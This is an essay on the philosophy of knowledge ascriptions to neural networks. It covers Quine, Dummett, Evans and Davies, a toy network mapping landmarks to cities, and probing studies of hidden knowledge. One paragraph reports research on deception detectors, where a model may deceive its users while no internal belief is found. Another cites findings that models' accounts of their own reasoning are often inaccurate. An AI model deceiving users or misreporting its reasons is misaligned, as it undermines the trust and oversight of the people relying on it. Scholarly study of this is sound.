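# Realist and instrumentalist accounts of what neural networks know

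## What it means to say that a network knows a fact

Realists and instrumentalists disagree about what makes it correct to say, for example, that a language model knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word of a text. A realist takes the statement to describe a state inside the model that carries the fact and helps produce the model's answers, while an instrumentalist takes it as a summary of what the model can do. Philosophers and linguists first had this dispute about people, whose speech in their native language fits rules of grammar that few of them can state.

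In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) describes a toy network with two possible outputs, "Paris" and "Berlin". Its inputs are unfinished sentences about tourist attractions, such as "The Brandenburg Gate is located in ..." or "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to ...". If training has gone well and the network completes all of these prompts correctly, does it know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris?

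### Inside the network

The network works on numbers throughout. It cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by weights of its own, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function. For a list of inputs $x$ the layer computes

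$$a = f(Wx + b)$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$, which then stay the same for every prompt. The layer computes the activations $a$ anew for each prompt. Transformers, the standard design for language models, alternate layers of roughly this kind with attention layers, which bring in information from earlier in the prompt. The last layer gives a probability for each possible output, here "Paris" and "Berlin".

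A neural network doesn't store the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as text. If the network holds this fact while nobody is using it, the fact must be in the weights, and a prompt about the tower then affects the activations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this with an older distinction between standing beliefs and current judgments. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. In a network, the counterpart of that standing belief would lie in the weights, and the counterpart of a judgment someone is making right now would lie in the activations.

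An observer usually cannot match single weights or units to single facts, because networks tend to use distributed representation, in which many units together encode an item and each unit helps encode many items. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they can match to a property or concept. A direction is a particular mix of units, such as a lot of unit 12, a little of unit 40 and the negative of unit 7. A space with many dimensions can contain far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis that networks use these extra directions to represent more features than a layer has neurons. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

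### Explicit knowledge, conformity and the ground between

Some computer systems know facts in a sense that hardly anyone disputes. The programmers of Cyc, a symbolic AI system from the 1980s, gave it a database of statements and rules. When a user asks such a system for the capital of France, it finds the stored statement "Paris is the capital of France" and returns "Paris" because of it. Neural networks, as Budding notes, lack this kind of knowledge, called explicit knowledge, because they do not consult stored sentences to produce an answer.

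Conformity is much weaker. Behaviour conforms to a rule if it fits the rule, whether or not anything in the system corresponds to the rule. The trouble is that behaviour which fits one rule generally fits others too. If a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly, its outputs may fit the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and fit equally well a rule about slitted and round pupils. The landmark network is no different. Suppose its prompts concern just three landmarks. Here are four sets of rules that could all fit its answers so far:

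| Rules | Route from prompt to answer |
|---|---|
| By landmark | Eiffel Tower → Paris; Sacré Coeur → Paris; Brandenburg Gate → Berlin |
| By country | Eiffel Tower → France; Sacré Coeur → France; Brandenburg Gate → Germany; then France → Paris, Germany → Berlin |
| By giveaway word | "gate" anywhere in the prompt → Berlin; otherwise → Paris |
| By whole prompt | a separate entry for every prompt, with its answer |

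More testing can eliminate some of these rule sets. A prompt like "Beyond the park gate stands the Eiffel Tower, in the city of ..." gets "Berlin" from the giveaway-word rules and "Paris" from the rest. But the rules by landmark and the rules by country agree on every prompt about these landmarks, whatever the wording. The list of whole prompts can agree with them too if it is long enough. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts, a finite number but far too many for any machine to store. Rule sets that agree on all possible inputs are extensionally equivalent, so no prompt can distinguish them.

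Implicit knowledge is knowledge that its possessor cannot state when asked. It is a disputed middle ground between explicit knowledge and conformity. If we say that the toy network implicitly knows the rules by landmark, we claim more than that its outputs fit the rules, but less than that it stores them as sentences. Full-sized language models complicate this a little because they readily output the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". But that sentence is another output to be explained, as is any account the model produces of how it reached its answer. Chalmers cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which such accounts often misdescribed the reasons for what a model had said.

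### Quine's challenge

The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that anyone had made sense of the idea that people can be guided by rules they cannot state. He was criticizing the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers unconsciously have a particular grammar in mind. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagines two extensionally equivalent grammars of English, which allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another school learn it from the second, and they all end up speaking alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. For Quine, a rule fits behavior if it describes it correctly, and guides behavior if it helps cause it, which requires that the person know the rule and be able to state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of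 native speakers who never studied either one. Quine would say that neither grammar guides these speakers, while on Chomsky's view they may still implicitly follow one of the two.

If two sets of rules fit a speaker's behaviour equally well and the speaker can state none of the rules, what makes it true that one set guides the behaviour? Asking the speaker does not answer this. Quine considers a sentence ABC that one grammar divides into AB and C and the other into A and BC. English speakers could vote on which division is real, but their votes would not settle the matter because nobody has yet explained what the question means.

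Quine argues that Chomsky's claim about the grammar in a speaker's head has content only where different grammars that are about equally simple fit the language. One could object that the simple grammar must be the one in the speaker's head, because any rival would be hopelessly complicated. Quine answers that linguists could then just pick the simplest grammar that fits and leave heads out of it. That seems right, and it helps with the landmark network. The rules by country are a serious rival to the rules by landmark, since they are about as short and give the same answers, whereas the list of $10^{47}$ prompts is far too long to be one.

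Quine left open the possibility of implicit guidance, but he asked for criteria and allowed that a speaker's readiness to accept certain transformations or inferences might supply them. His demand mixes a question about evidence (how could anyone find out which rules are at work?) with a question about truth (what would their being at work consist in?). Much better evidence is available for networks than was available for speakers in 1970. Engineers can record every weight and activation, change any of them, and see which answers change. If a network works by country, altering the step from France to Paris should disturb its answers about the Eiffel Tower and Sacré Coeur together. The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies built their account of implicit knowledge on shared causes of this kind. The question about truth remains even with complete access to the numbers, because someone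 still has to say which arrangements of weights and activations count as using one rule rather than another.

### The two readings

A knowledge ascription is a statement that someone or something knows a fact or rule. Realists count it as true only if some internal state of the system carries that fact or rule and helps cause the behaviour the ascription explains. Instrumentalists count it as correct if it summarises and predicts what the system can do, whatever the system's internal states.

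The readings differ on two networks that give identical answers to every prompt, one working by landmark and the other from the impossibly long list. An instrumentalist holds that both know exactly the same things about Paris, while a realist can say that only one of them knows where the Eiffel Tower is.

Both readings have a history in the philosophy of language. Michael Dummett held that ascribing implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning to speakers is a way of describing their ability to speak. Tsai's *Can, or Should, Dummett Solve the Delivery Problem?* calls this an "instrumental construal" and contrasts it with the psychological realism of Davies and Christopher Peacocke. The same distinction appears in debates about the brain. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito's *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) describes realists as holding that neural representations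 exist and are scientifically useful, and instrumentalists as holding that they are useful fictions. Eliminationists want science to drop representations. The instrumentalist reading of knowledge ascriptions is weaker than the claim that representations are fictions. A network may have states that carry facts, but on this reading the correctness of the ascription does not depend on them.

Realists and instrumentalists can use the same evidence, but they differ over what an explanation has to get right. An instrumentalist may study the weights because doing so improves predictions, and a realist may treat good test results as evidence of an internal state. *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge* (Lam, 2022) distinguishes methods that give only statistical support for their explanations from methods that search the system for components with an interpretation. LIME, which approximates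 a model's outputs near a given input with a simpler model, is one of the statistical methods. Lam considers explanations from internal components more valuable, as one would expect a realist to. An instrumentalist would want evidence that those explanations predict better.

### Three questions that run together

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations in a middle layer of the landmark network. The pattern appears whenever a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, and when they remove it the network stops answering "Paris". It is tempting to announce that they have found the network's knowledge of where the tower is. That announcement answers three questions at once:

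1. Is there an internal state that does the work?
2. Does that state have content, and if so, what content?
3. Does having a state with that content amount to knowledge?

The experiment suggests that the state helps produce the model's answer, but it doesn't settle what the state represents. The state might represent that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, or only that the word "Paris" tends to follow the words "Eiffel Tower". It might also be a step in the calculation that represents nothing. Williams and colleagues trace some of the confusion to the word "feature", which researchers use both for the direction inside a model and for the thing in the world that the direction stands for. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content.

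A state can reliably correlate with something without representing it. Ramstead and colleagues, discussing the philosopher William Ramsey, use the example of a tan. Skin darkens with exposure to the sun, but nobody thinks that a tan represents the sun. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that a mapping between a language model's internal states and states of the world does not by itself show that the model represents the world, since models with different architectures can have similar internal geometry without being sensitive to the same property of their inputs.

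Knowledge may require still more. Many philosophers have taken it to require a justified true belief, and it seems that no one could know the capital of France without some concept of France and of a capital. Budding sets these requirements aside and argues only that language models can have the causal structure that Davies described. Chalmers suggests that researchers work with "generalized" attitudes, counterparts of belief and desire that do not require a mind. Both approaches are reasonable, but a result about causal structure or generalized belief does not by itself show whether a model knows something in the ordinary sense.

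On the realist reading, a network knows a fact only if it has the relevant internal state and that state has the relevant content. These conditions are only necessary, so a realist can accept that both are met and still deny that the network knows anything. The instrumentalist reading lets someone ascribe knowledge without establishing whether either condition is met.

### What hangs on the answers

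The choice between the two accounts matters most immediately for prediction. Budding recounts a case from Lapuschkin and colleagues, who examined an image classifier that correctly labelled pictures of horses by detecting a watermark found in all the horse pictures in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test score did not reveal the problem. "It knows what horses look like" summarized the results well but would have been a poor guide to how the classifier would label pictures from anywhere else. An instrumentalist can fairly reply that the ascription was wrong by instrumentalist standards too, because it predicted badly outside the test. But someone has to decide whether to rely on a model before the new pictures arrive, and knowing what produces its answers helps them decide.

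Suppose engineers want to correct the landmark network after it starts placing the Brandenburg Gate in Paris. If all its answers about the gate depend on one internal state, a single change should correct them. If the network processes each wording of the question separately, engineers will have to repair each process and may miss some. Researchers who edit facts in language models by changing a few weights are in effect assuming that the answers depend on a shared state.

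The hardest cases concern what a model knows but does not output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge by ranking. Take a question $q$, a set of correct answers $a$ and a set of plausible wrong answers $\tilde a$, and let $S$ be any method of scoring answers with the help of the model. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

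$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of all pairs}}$$

If "Paris" and "the city of Paris" are correct answers and "Berlin" and "Rome" are wrong ones, there are four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. A method that ranks the wrong answer higher in one pair scores 0.75. Gekhman and colleagues compared methods that use only the model's output probabilities with a probe, a small model they trained to predict correctness from the activations. They say that the model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than every output-based method. They tested three open-weight models on about 1,700 questions, and the probe did better on all three, with an average relative improvement of 40% (57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right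 answer in 1,000 attempts.

On the instrumentalist reading, whether that is knowledge depends on what the system can do. If only the model's outputs count, there is little knowledge to ascribe in those 9% of cases. If the combined abilities of the model and the probe count, there is a good deal, but it is less clear whose knowledge it is. The realist reading is no easier to apply, because it requires a state that helps to cause the behaviour it explains, and in these cases the model's answers are wrong. A realist would want evidence that the model's own processing somewhere uses what the probe reads.

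The same difficulty affects attempts to detect when a model is lying, since a detector has to compare the model's outputs with its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) favours a pragmatic approach, ascribing beliefs to a model where this helps to predict its behaviour. The paper also warns that a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. It adds that beliefs and desires could conceivably describe an agent well even if the agent has no easily accessible internal representation of them. A detector that searches the activations for a belief could then find nothing, even if the model was deceiving its users by every behavioural test.

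## Dummett's account of implicit knowledge as a description of an ability

In the 1970s the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett proposed a way to credit people with knowing things about their own language that they cannot state, without claiming anything about what goes on inside them. He soon decided that speaking a language is more than an ability and gave up part of the proposal. The early version gives instrumentalists about neural networks much of what they want, and his reasons for revising it are also relevant to networks.

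### Axioms for words, theorems for sentences

A theory of meaning, in Dummett's sense, covers one particular language, and anyone who has it can work out from it what each sentence of that language means. Its axioms deal mostly with single words and its theorems with whole sentences. Here is a very small one, in English, for a scrap of German:

1. "Paris" denotes Paris.
2. An object satisfies "ist alt" if and only if it is old.
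3. A sentence made up of a name followed by a predicate is true if and only if the object that the name denotes satisfies the predicate.

By axiom 3, "Paris ist alt" is true if and only if the object that "Paris" denotes satisfies "ist alt". By axiom 1, that object is Paris, and axiom 2 lets us replace "satisfies 'ist alt'" with "is old". This gives the theorem that "Paris ist alt" is true if and only if Paris is old. A language with 100 names and 100 predicates has 10,000 sentences of this form, and 201 axioms are enough to derive a theorem for each. If the language also has words like "und" and "nicht", which speakers can use repeatedly in one sentence, a finite list of axioms yields infinitely many theorems.

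The logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to define truth along these lines for certain formal languages, and the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed doing the same for natural languages. In *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, Wright (1986) lists the questions that philosophers hoped such theories would help answer: how people with finite abilities can understand a potentially infinite number of sentences, how they can learn a language in a finite time, and how they understand sentences they have never encountered.

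Hardly any speaker could state such a theory, but there are reasons to say that speakers know it. Tsai points out that someone who understands "a is F" and "b is G" will probably understand "b is F" on first hearing, which suggests some grasp of the parts and of how they combine. Dummett's own reason was that people speak with purposes, and what they can intend depends on what they know about what they are doing. But he argued that this knowledge cannot be explicit. If speakers had to state the theory in the language it describes, they would already need to understand that language. If they stated it in a different language, they would need a theory of that one too, and so on without end.

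### The theory as a picture of an ability

In *What is a Theory of Meaning? (II)* (1976), in a passage that Tsai quotes, Dummett wrote that a theory of meaning will "represent the practical ability possessed by a speaker as consisting in his grasp" of a set of propositions. He added that we cannot demand more of someone with a practical ability than implicit knowledge of the propositions "by means of which we give a theoretical representation of that ability". On this account, the speaker has an ability, and the theorist uses the propositions to describe it.

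On this proposal, each theorem corresponds to a particular ability. The theorem about "Paris ist alt" corresponds to the ability to use that sentence correctly and respond to it when others use it. The axioms show how such abilities are connected. The axiom for "Paris" links the ability to use "Paris ist alt" with the ability to use "Paris ist groß" and every other sentence containing the name. Dummett gave a good reason for starting from sentences in the lecture now known as *What Do I Know When I Know a Language?*, which appeared in Spanish as *Conocimiento práctico y conocimiento del lenguaje* (1978). Except in special contexts, nobody can assert, ask or promise anything with less than a sentence. Someone who says only "Paris", with no context, will get a reply like "What about it?"

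In *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* (1991), Dummett looked back on this method as "feigning to attribute" knowledge of the theory to people who have the ability. The method was stricter than "feigning" suggests. Even if the knowledge is only a device for describing an ability, Dummett did not allow a theorist to ascribe just any propositions from which the right theorems followed.

### The manifestation requirement

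Dummett held that anyone who ascribes a piece of knowledge must explain what would count as showing it in use. Philosophers call this the manifestation requirement. Weiss (2002), in *Knowledge of the meaning-theory*, presents it as the second of two steps. Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, took the first by bringing speakers' knowledge into the theory of meaning, and Dummett took the second by asking what justifies us in ascribing that knowledge.

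Dummett argues that a theorist who has stated what a speaker knows must also say what having that knowledge consists in. One reason is to avoid circularity. We can usually explain what it is to know that Paris is old by saying that the person understands the sentence "Paris is old", or some equivalent, and knows that it is true. But this explanation assumes that the person understands a sentence, so it can't explain how people understand sentences in the first place.

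Dummett draws a second argument, about communication, from Frege. Suppose that Anna's words got their meaning from processes hidden inside her. Ben could then only guess that he understood them as she did. If nothing in her use of the words could ever confirm his guess, communication would rest on faith. If her use could confirm it, that use would settle what she meant, and the hidden processes would be irrelevant to meaning. The argument is strong against processes that nobody else could ever check, but weaker against states of a brain or a network, which other people can examine. Dummett answers that inner processes explain, at best, the mechanism by which people come to attach meanings to their words.

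The requirement excludes some ascriptions. Dummett borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein: a dog can expect its master to come home, but it cannot expect him to come home next Tuesday, because nothing it could do would show that expectation. To meet the requirement for a statement in a human language, speakers have to master two sides of its use that Dummett distinguishes. They have to know what evidence or premises would establish the statement, and what follows from it, including how it bears on what to do. Someone who says "The bridge is closed" at the right moments and then tries to drive across has mastered at most the first side.

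### Indifference to mechanism

Dummett's account concerns the form in which speakers have their knowledge available when they need it, not how the brain produces speech. He writes, "How the storage is effected is of no concern to philosophy."

Dummett defends this indifference with a story about a Martian who studies chess players as natural objects, without realising that they have intentions. The Martian can examine two players with its instruments and predict every move of their game. According to Dummett, it still doesn't know the rules. Some moves never occur because the rules forbid them, some because they would be stupid, and some because they are so brilliant that nobody has thought of them. The Martian's theory does not distinguish these cases.

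The story gives good reason to think that a causal theory which ignores purposes leaves something out, but it doesn't show that causes are irrelevant to which rules a player is following. If two sets of rules allow exactly the same moves, an account of the players' purposes may not tell us which set they are following either. Quine raised this kind of case against Chomsky.

### A theory that would be enough

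Davidson went further than Dummett by not ascribing the theory to speakers at all. He accepted the philosopher John Foster's suggestion to ask for "a theory whose knowledge would suffice" for understanding a language. The claim is then that if someone knew this theory, they could interpret the speakers. As Tsai quotes him, Davidson held only that people "speak and understand in accord with a theory", which we need when describing what they can do.

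Dummett asked why, if speakers don't know the theory, we should describe their competence in such a roundabout way instead of just saying what they can do. By 1991, his answer was that speakers do have knowledge, and that the theory sets out its content in an organised form that the speakers' knowledge lacks.

Tsai sides with Davidson and uses his example of Mrs Malaprop, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Tsai imagines a community in which everyone can recite a complete theory of meaning for English. Her hearers get the wrong meaning from the theory, yet they can work out what she meant. Tsai infers that knowing such a theory is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding people. The example shows that it isn't sufficient, but is less convincing on necessity, because the hearers still have to understand "nice" and the rest of the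 phrase in the ordinary way, and know the words "arrangement" and "epithets" to find the intended meaning.

### Swimming and speaking Spanish

Another objection to the ability account, which Dummett himself came to press, is that having an ability is not enough for knowledge. Heck (2006), in *Reason and Language*, traces Dummett's change of mind to criticism from the philosopher John McDowell, who complained that Dummett made speech look as if it involved no thought. Heck thinks Dummett in effect conceded the point.

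In the 1978 lecture (also available in French as *Que connaît-on lorsqu'on connaît un langage?*, 2009), Dummett starts from a P. G. Wodehouse joke in which a character, asked whether she can speak Spanish, replies that she doesn't know because she has never tried. The same answer about swimming would not be absurd in the same way, because a person who has never swum still knows what swimming is, can tell whether others are doing it, and can jump in and try, while a person who has never learned Spanish doesn't know what to try. So learning Spanish largely means finding out what speaking Spanish is, and Dummett counts this as gaining knowledge.

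Dummett later observed that people don't normally have to test themselves to find out whether they understand something, though he admits they can be wrong. If a friend asks whether you followed a remark in a foreign-language broadcast, you can usually answer right away. But if understanding were just an ability, Dummett argues, it would make sense to reply to "Do you understand the word 'anaphora'?" with "I have no idea: try me out".

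Both examples depend on the idea that speech is a rational activity. Heck contrasts coughing, which merely happens to a person, with telling one's wife that one loves her. Heck also discusses the philosopher Paul Grice's example of a professor whose reference for a student mentions only punctuality and excellent penmanship. Readers infer that the professor has a low opinion of the student by asking why he wrote only that. They could not ask this unless he wrote those words for reasons, knowing what they meant.

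One can accept all this and still doubt that it separates knowledge from know-how. Waights Hickman, in *Practical Knowledge and Linguistic Competence*, argues that mastery of a language is a kind of know-how, and that know-how is itself knowledge of propositions, much of it implicit. On this view, the 1976 essay was wrong to equate know-how with ability, since a piano teacher whose arthritis keeps her from playing still knows how to play. The thesis also discusses a possible counterexample to the claim that understanding is knowledge. Someone trying to mislead Anne about a word's meaning accidentally tells her the correct one, and she seems to understand the word perfectly well. Many philosophers would deny that a belief acquired by such luck is knowledge, so understanding may be an unusual kind of knowledge, or not knowledge at all.

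### How far implicit knowledge stretches

Once Dummett took the knowledge seriously, he also defined implicit knowledge more strictly. People show it partly in practice and partly by being ready to accept a correct statement of what they know. In the 1978 lecture he imagines someone who learns chess without hearing any of the rules, only by having every illegal move corrected. After some thought, this person would be bound to recognise the rules if someone presented them, and so knows them implicitly. Dummett also gives a real example from English spelling. Most people who write "fitting" but "crediting" could not say when to double the consonant. If they hear that it doubles only when the last syllable is stressed and has a short vowel, they are likely to agree that they have been following this rule.

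Under that definition, speakers do not implicitly know a theory of meaning for their language, because most would not understand it and those who did would probably argue about whether it was correct. Dummett says that the concept of implicit knowledge "will snap" if we stretch it over a whole native language. He concludes that people know different parts of their language in different ways. Some of their knowledge is explicit, such as the definitions of words they learned late. Some is a purely practical ability to follow rules of inflection and phrase-building. The deepest part consists of many acquired practices that together make up a grasp of what sentences mean.

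In the preface to *The Seas of Language* (1993), Dummett still held that speaking a language requires knowledge, since a person may have a mere ability to do something without knowing how they do it. But he no longer had a positive account of this knowledge. In a passage published the same year, which Tsai also quotes, he called mastery of a language more than a practical ability, "but something exceedingly difficult to describe".

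### Whether Dummett was an instrumentalist

Interpreters disagree about how literally Dummett meant his ascriptions of implicit knowledge. Wright cites him for the view that speakers actually believe the axioms of the theory, and that these beliefs help to explain behaviour as other beliefs do. Wright thinks that an objection by Gareth Evans probably defeats this view. Evans objects that people can use an ordinary belief for any number of purposes, but would only ever use knowledge of an axiom to interpret sentences. Tsai takes Dummett to ascribe the theory to speakers purely as a device for making their speech intelligible.

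Wright's reading refers to a work of 1984, while Tsai's relies mainly on the 1976 essay and the 1991 remark about "feigning". The remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a passage about what we could say if linguistic competence were simply a practical ability. The opening sentence of that passage contains the words "as I once did say", which Tsai's quotation omits, and a few lines later Dummett denies that competence is a pure practical ability. Tsai does recognise elsewhere that Dummett wanted competence to involve knowledge as well as ability.

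The 1976 proposal therefore counts as an instrumentalist reading, with the added condition that any knowledge we ascribe to speakers must be able to show in their use of language. Dummett's later view fits neither the instrumentalist nor the realist reading well. He holds that speakers have real knowledge, which is more than an instrumentalist needs. But he gives the realist no support, because he describes a theory of meaning as a systematisation of that knowledge rather than a faithful description of it, and he denies that philosophy needs a causal account of speech.

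### Describing an ability and explaining it

On Dummett's 1976 account, to say that a German speaker knows the axioms for the words in "Paris ist groß" is to describe a set of related abilities, one of which is understanding that sentence. If we then say that she understands the sentence the first time she hears it because she knows the axioms, our explanation seems to include the thing it was supposed to explain.

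Dummett wrote in 1993 that knowledge explains an ability "only in so far as it delivers relevant information" when someone needs it, and he admitted that nobody had an account of how implicit knowledge does this. Tsai calls this the delivery problem and thinks Dummett could not have solved it without turning to psychology.

One reply is that Dummett sought a different kind of understanding. Dummett says that we make sense of an unfamiliar ceremony by describing the practice and the institutions around it, without needing to predict exactly what the participants will do. This reply is fair if the question is what a language is, but it does not answer Wright's questions about how people manage to learn and use one.

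An instrumentalist could add that the axioms are justified because they support predictions. If a learner can already use "Paris" in some sentences and "ist groß" in others, the axioms lead us to expect that she will understand "Paris ist groß". A bare list of theorems gives no reason to expect this. This reply justifies the axioms as tools for prediction, but if the predictions keep proving right, the account doesn't explain what it is about the learner that makes them right. In the division of labour Wright describes, philosophers work out what axioms would be enough, which is the only part the 1976 proposal covers, and scientists find out whether anything in actual speakers corresponds to them.

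### The landmark network

The toy network completes prompts about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". On the 1976 account, that ability is enough for us to represent the network as knowing that the tower is in Paris, whatever its weights are. If a machine could store the list of $10^{47}$ prompts and gave the same answers, we could ascribe the same knowledge to it.

The rules by country fail the manifestation requirement. They describe the network as placing the tower in France before it gets to Paris. But the network's only outputs are "Paris" and "Berlin", so nothing it can do would show that it places the tower in France, just as nothing the dog can do would show that it expects its master next Tuesday. A follower of Dummett should therefore prefer the rules by landmark, even if engineers opened the network and found a step that seemed to represent France. Davidson's condition is looser, and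 both sets of rules meet it because anyone who knew either set could give the right answers. A full-sized language model can answer questions about countries, so it has a way to show the extra knowledge.

Even the knowledge about Paris ascribed to the toy network seems slight compared with what Dummett expected of speakers. The network gives an answer when prompted but cannot do anything else with the information. It resembles a child who has learned to say "Doggie" on seeing a dog but doesn't take his mother's "Doggie" from the next room as news that a dog is there. Dummett says that such a child has only a training, not linguistic knowledge. Large language models do much better because they can draw consequences from a statement as well as produce it. The later Dummett would still ask whether they produce their outputs as agents acting for reasons. In the 1978 lecture, he distinguishes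 translating from understanding by remarking that a very skilfully programmed computer could in principle translate between two languages without understanding either. He does not argue that a computer could never understand.

Dummett's stricter definition of implicit knowledge, which requires speakers to recognise a statement of the principle that has been guiding them, is also hard to apply to neural networks. The toy network cannot recognise a statement of its rules, so it does not meet the definition. A language model will readily agree that it follows some rule, but that rule may not be the one that actually guided it, since models' accounts of their own reasons are often wrong.

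Suppose researchers find a direction in the network's activations and label it "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". For Dummett, this would be a discovery about how the network stores information. It would not establish that the network knew the fact, and failing to find such a direction would not be evidence that the network didn't know it. He would also have questioned the label. Some philosophers explain how a speaker connects a word with a concept by saying that an image comes to mind, and Dummett objects that we then have to ask what makes the image stand for that concept. The same question applies to the direction, and on his approach the answer would have to come from what the network does with prompts and answers.

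This makes it hard for the account to accommodate hidden knowledge, such as the cases in which a probe ranked the right answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The model has not shown in use what the probe can extract. But Dummett allows that a person who fails to answer when woken in the middle of the night, or in a crisis, may still know the answer, and he deliberately leaves it vague how much prompting is allowable before a reply stops counting as the speaker's own knowledge. If a differently worded question drew the right answer from the model, he could accept that the model had known it. He thought, though, that Plato allowed far more prompting than is reasonable in the *Meno*, where Socrates coaxes a geometrical proof out of an untaught slave.

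## Evans's and Davies's account of implicit knowledge as a causal structure

The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans tried to explain why the axioms predict what a speaker will understand, which Dummett's 1976 account had not done. In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), he took the axioms to describe the causes behind a speaker's abilities, so two people who understand every sentence alike can still differ in what they implicitly know. Martin Davies later turned this proposal into a general condition on systems with meaningful inputs and outputs. Both called this kind of implicit knowledge tacit knowledge.

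### A language of a hundred sentences

Evans imagined a language with ten names ("a", "b" and so on) and ten predicates ("F", "G" and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name "a" denotes John and "b" denotes Harry, while "F" means bald and "G" means happy. "Fa" is therefore true if and only if John is bald, and "Gb" is true if and only if Harry is happy.

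One theory of meaning for this language, T1, is a list of 100 axioms, one per sentence. In T1, the "a" shared by "Fa" and "Ga" has no meaning of its own, like the "cat" in "cattle". A more structured theory, T2, has 21 axioms of the same kinds as the small theory for German: ten for the names, ten for the predicates and a compositional axiom for combining a name with a predicate. Its 100 theorems are exactly the axioms of T1.

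A speaker who gets all 100 sentences right fits both theories, which is a small version of Quine's problem of the two grammars. Evans made the problem harder by keeping the language finite. No finite list could cover infinitely many sentences, so an infinite language would have ruled out T1.

### Dispositions and the states behind them

For Evans, to say that someone tacitly knows a theory of meaning is to ascribe "a set of dispositions" to that person, in the words that *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) quotes from him. There is one disposition for each expression that has its own axiom. Write $K(\Phi,\Psi)$ for "she tacitly knows that the predicate $\Phi$ applies to exactly the things that are $\Psi$". To know tacitly that "a" denotes John is then to have a disposition such that, for every $\Phi$ and $\Psi$,

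$$K(\Phi,\Psi)\ \text{and she hears}\ \Phi a \;\Rightarrow\; \text{she judges that}\ \Phi a\ \text{is true iff John is}\ \Psi$$

where "iff" is short for "if and only if". If she has the right tacit knowledge of "F" and hears "Fa", for instance, she judges that the utterance is true if and only if John is bald. Evans defined tacit knowledge of a predicate in the same way, with the roles exchanged. Someone tacitly knows that "F" applies to bald things if, whenever she tacitly knows what a name denotes and hears "F" coupled with it, she takes the utterance to be true if and only if that object is bald.

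These definitions don't yet favour T2, because they concern judgements about whole sentences, and a list of 100 dispositions could describe the same judgements. Evans therefore asked his readers to take "disposition" in what he called a full-blooded sense. A glass is fragile in this sense if it has some underlying state that would cause it to break when struck, whereas a thin sense requires only that it would break.

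With this addition, the theories imply different things about speakers. A speaker who tacitly knows T1 has 100 distinct states, each underlying her understanding of one sentence. A speaker who tacitly knows T2 has 20, one for each word. Two of these states help explain her reaction to any one sentence, and each state helps explain her reactions to the ten sentences that contain its word.

### Davies's mirroring condition

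Davies made the match between theory and speaker more exact. Wherever the derivations of several theorems share an axiom, the speaker's processing of those sentences has to share a cause. Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, trace this "mirror constraint" to his work of 1981 and 1987. In symbols, let $D(s)$ be the set of axioms that we need to derive the theorem for sentence $s$. The speaker must have a separate component $m(A)$ for each axiom $A$, such that

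$$m(A)\ \text{helps to cause her response to}\ s \iff A \in D(s)$$

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, called Evans's and Davies's account the best account of tacit knowledge then available. On her reading, having a causal structure that parallels the logical structure of a theory is necessary and sufficient for tacitly knowing that theory.

A component that plays this role is called a causal common factor. A system is causally systematic relative to a pattern of meanings if it has the common factors that the pattern calls for. The landmark network, for example, could have a shared cause for its answers to prompts about the Eiffel Tower without having one for the larger pattern of prompts about anything in France. As Budding applies the condition, the network has tacit knowledge of where the tower is only if a single process mediates all its answers to Eiffel Tower prompts. A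 network that had memorised each prompt with its answer would not meet this condition, because it would have a separate process for each prompt.

Dummett's manifestation requirement excluded the rules by country for the toy network. Under Davies's condition, whether they are excluded depends on the network's internal structure. If the answers about the Eiffel Tower and Sacré Coeur go through a common step, and those about the Brandenburg Gate go through a different one, the rules by country become a possible account of what the network knows, even though they change none of the outputs.

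### Syst and List

Davies also used an example about reading aloud, in which 15 letter-sound rules cover 125 three-letter strings. Each position has five possible letters, which gives $5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125$ strings and $5 + 5 + 5 = 15$ rules. A rule about the first letter, such as that an initial "b" has the sound /b/, applies to the $5 \times 5 = 25$ strings that begin with that letter.

His two subjects, Syst and List, agree on how to pronounce every string. Syst has 15 components, one per rule, and three of them contribute to the pronunciation of any string. List has 125 separate connections, each linking one string to its pronunciation. Both conform to the 15 rules, but only Syst has tacit knowledge of them. If the component for initial "b" breaks, Syst has trouble with 25 strings, while a single broken connection in List affects only one.

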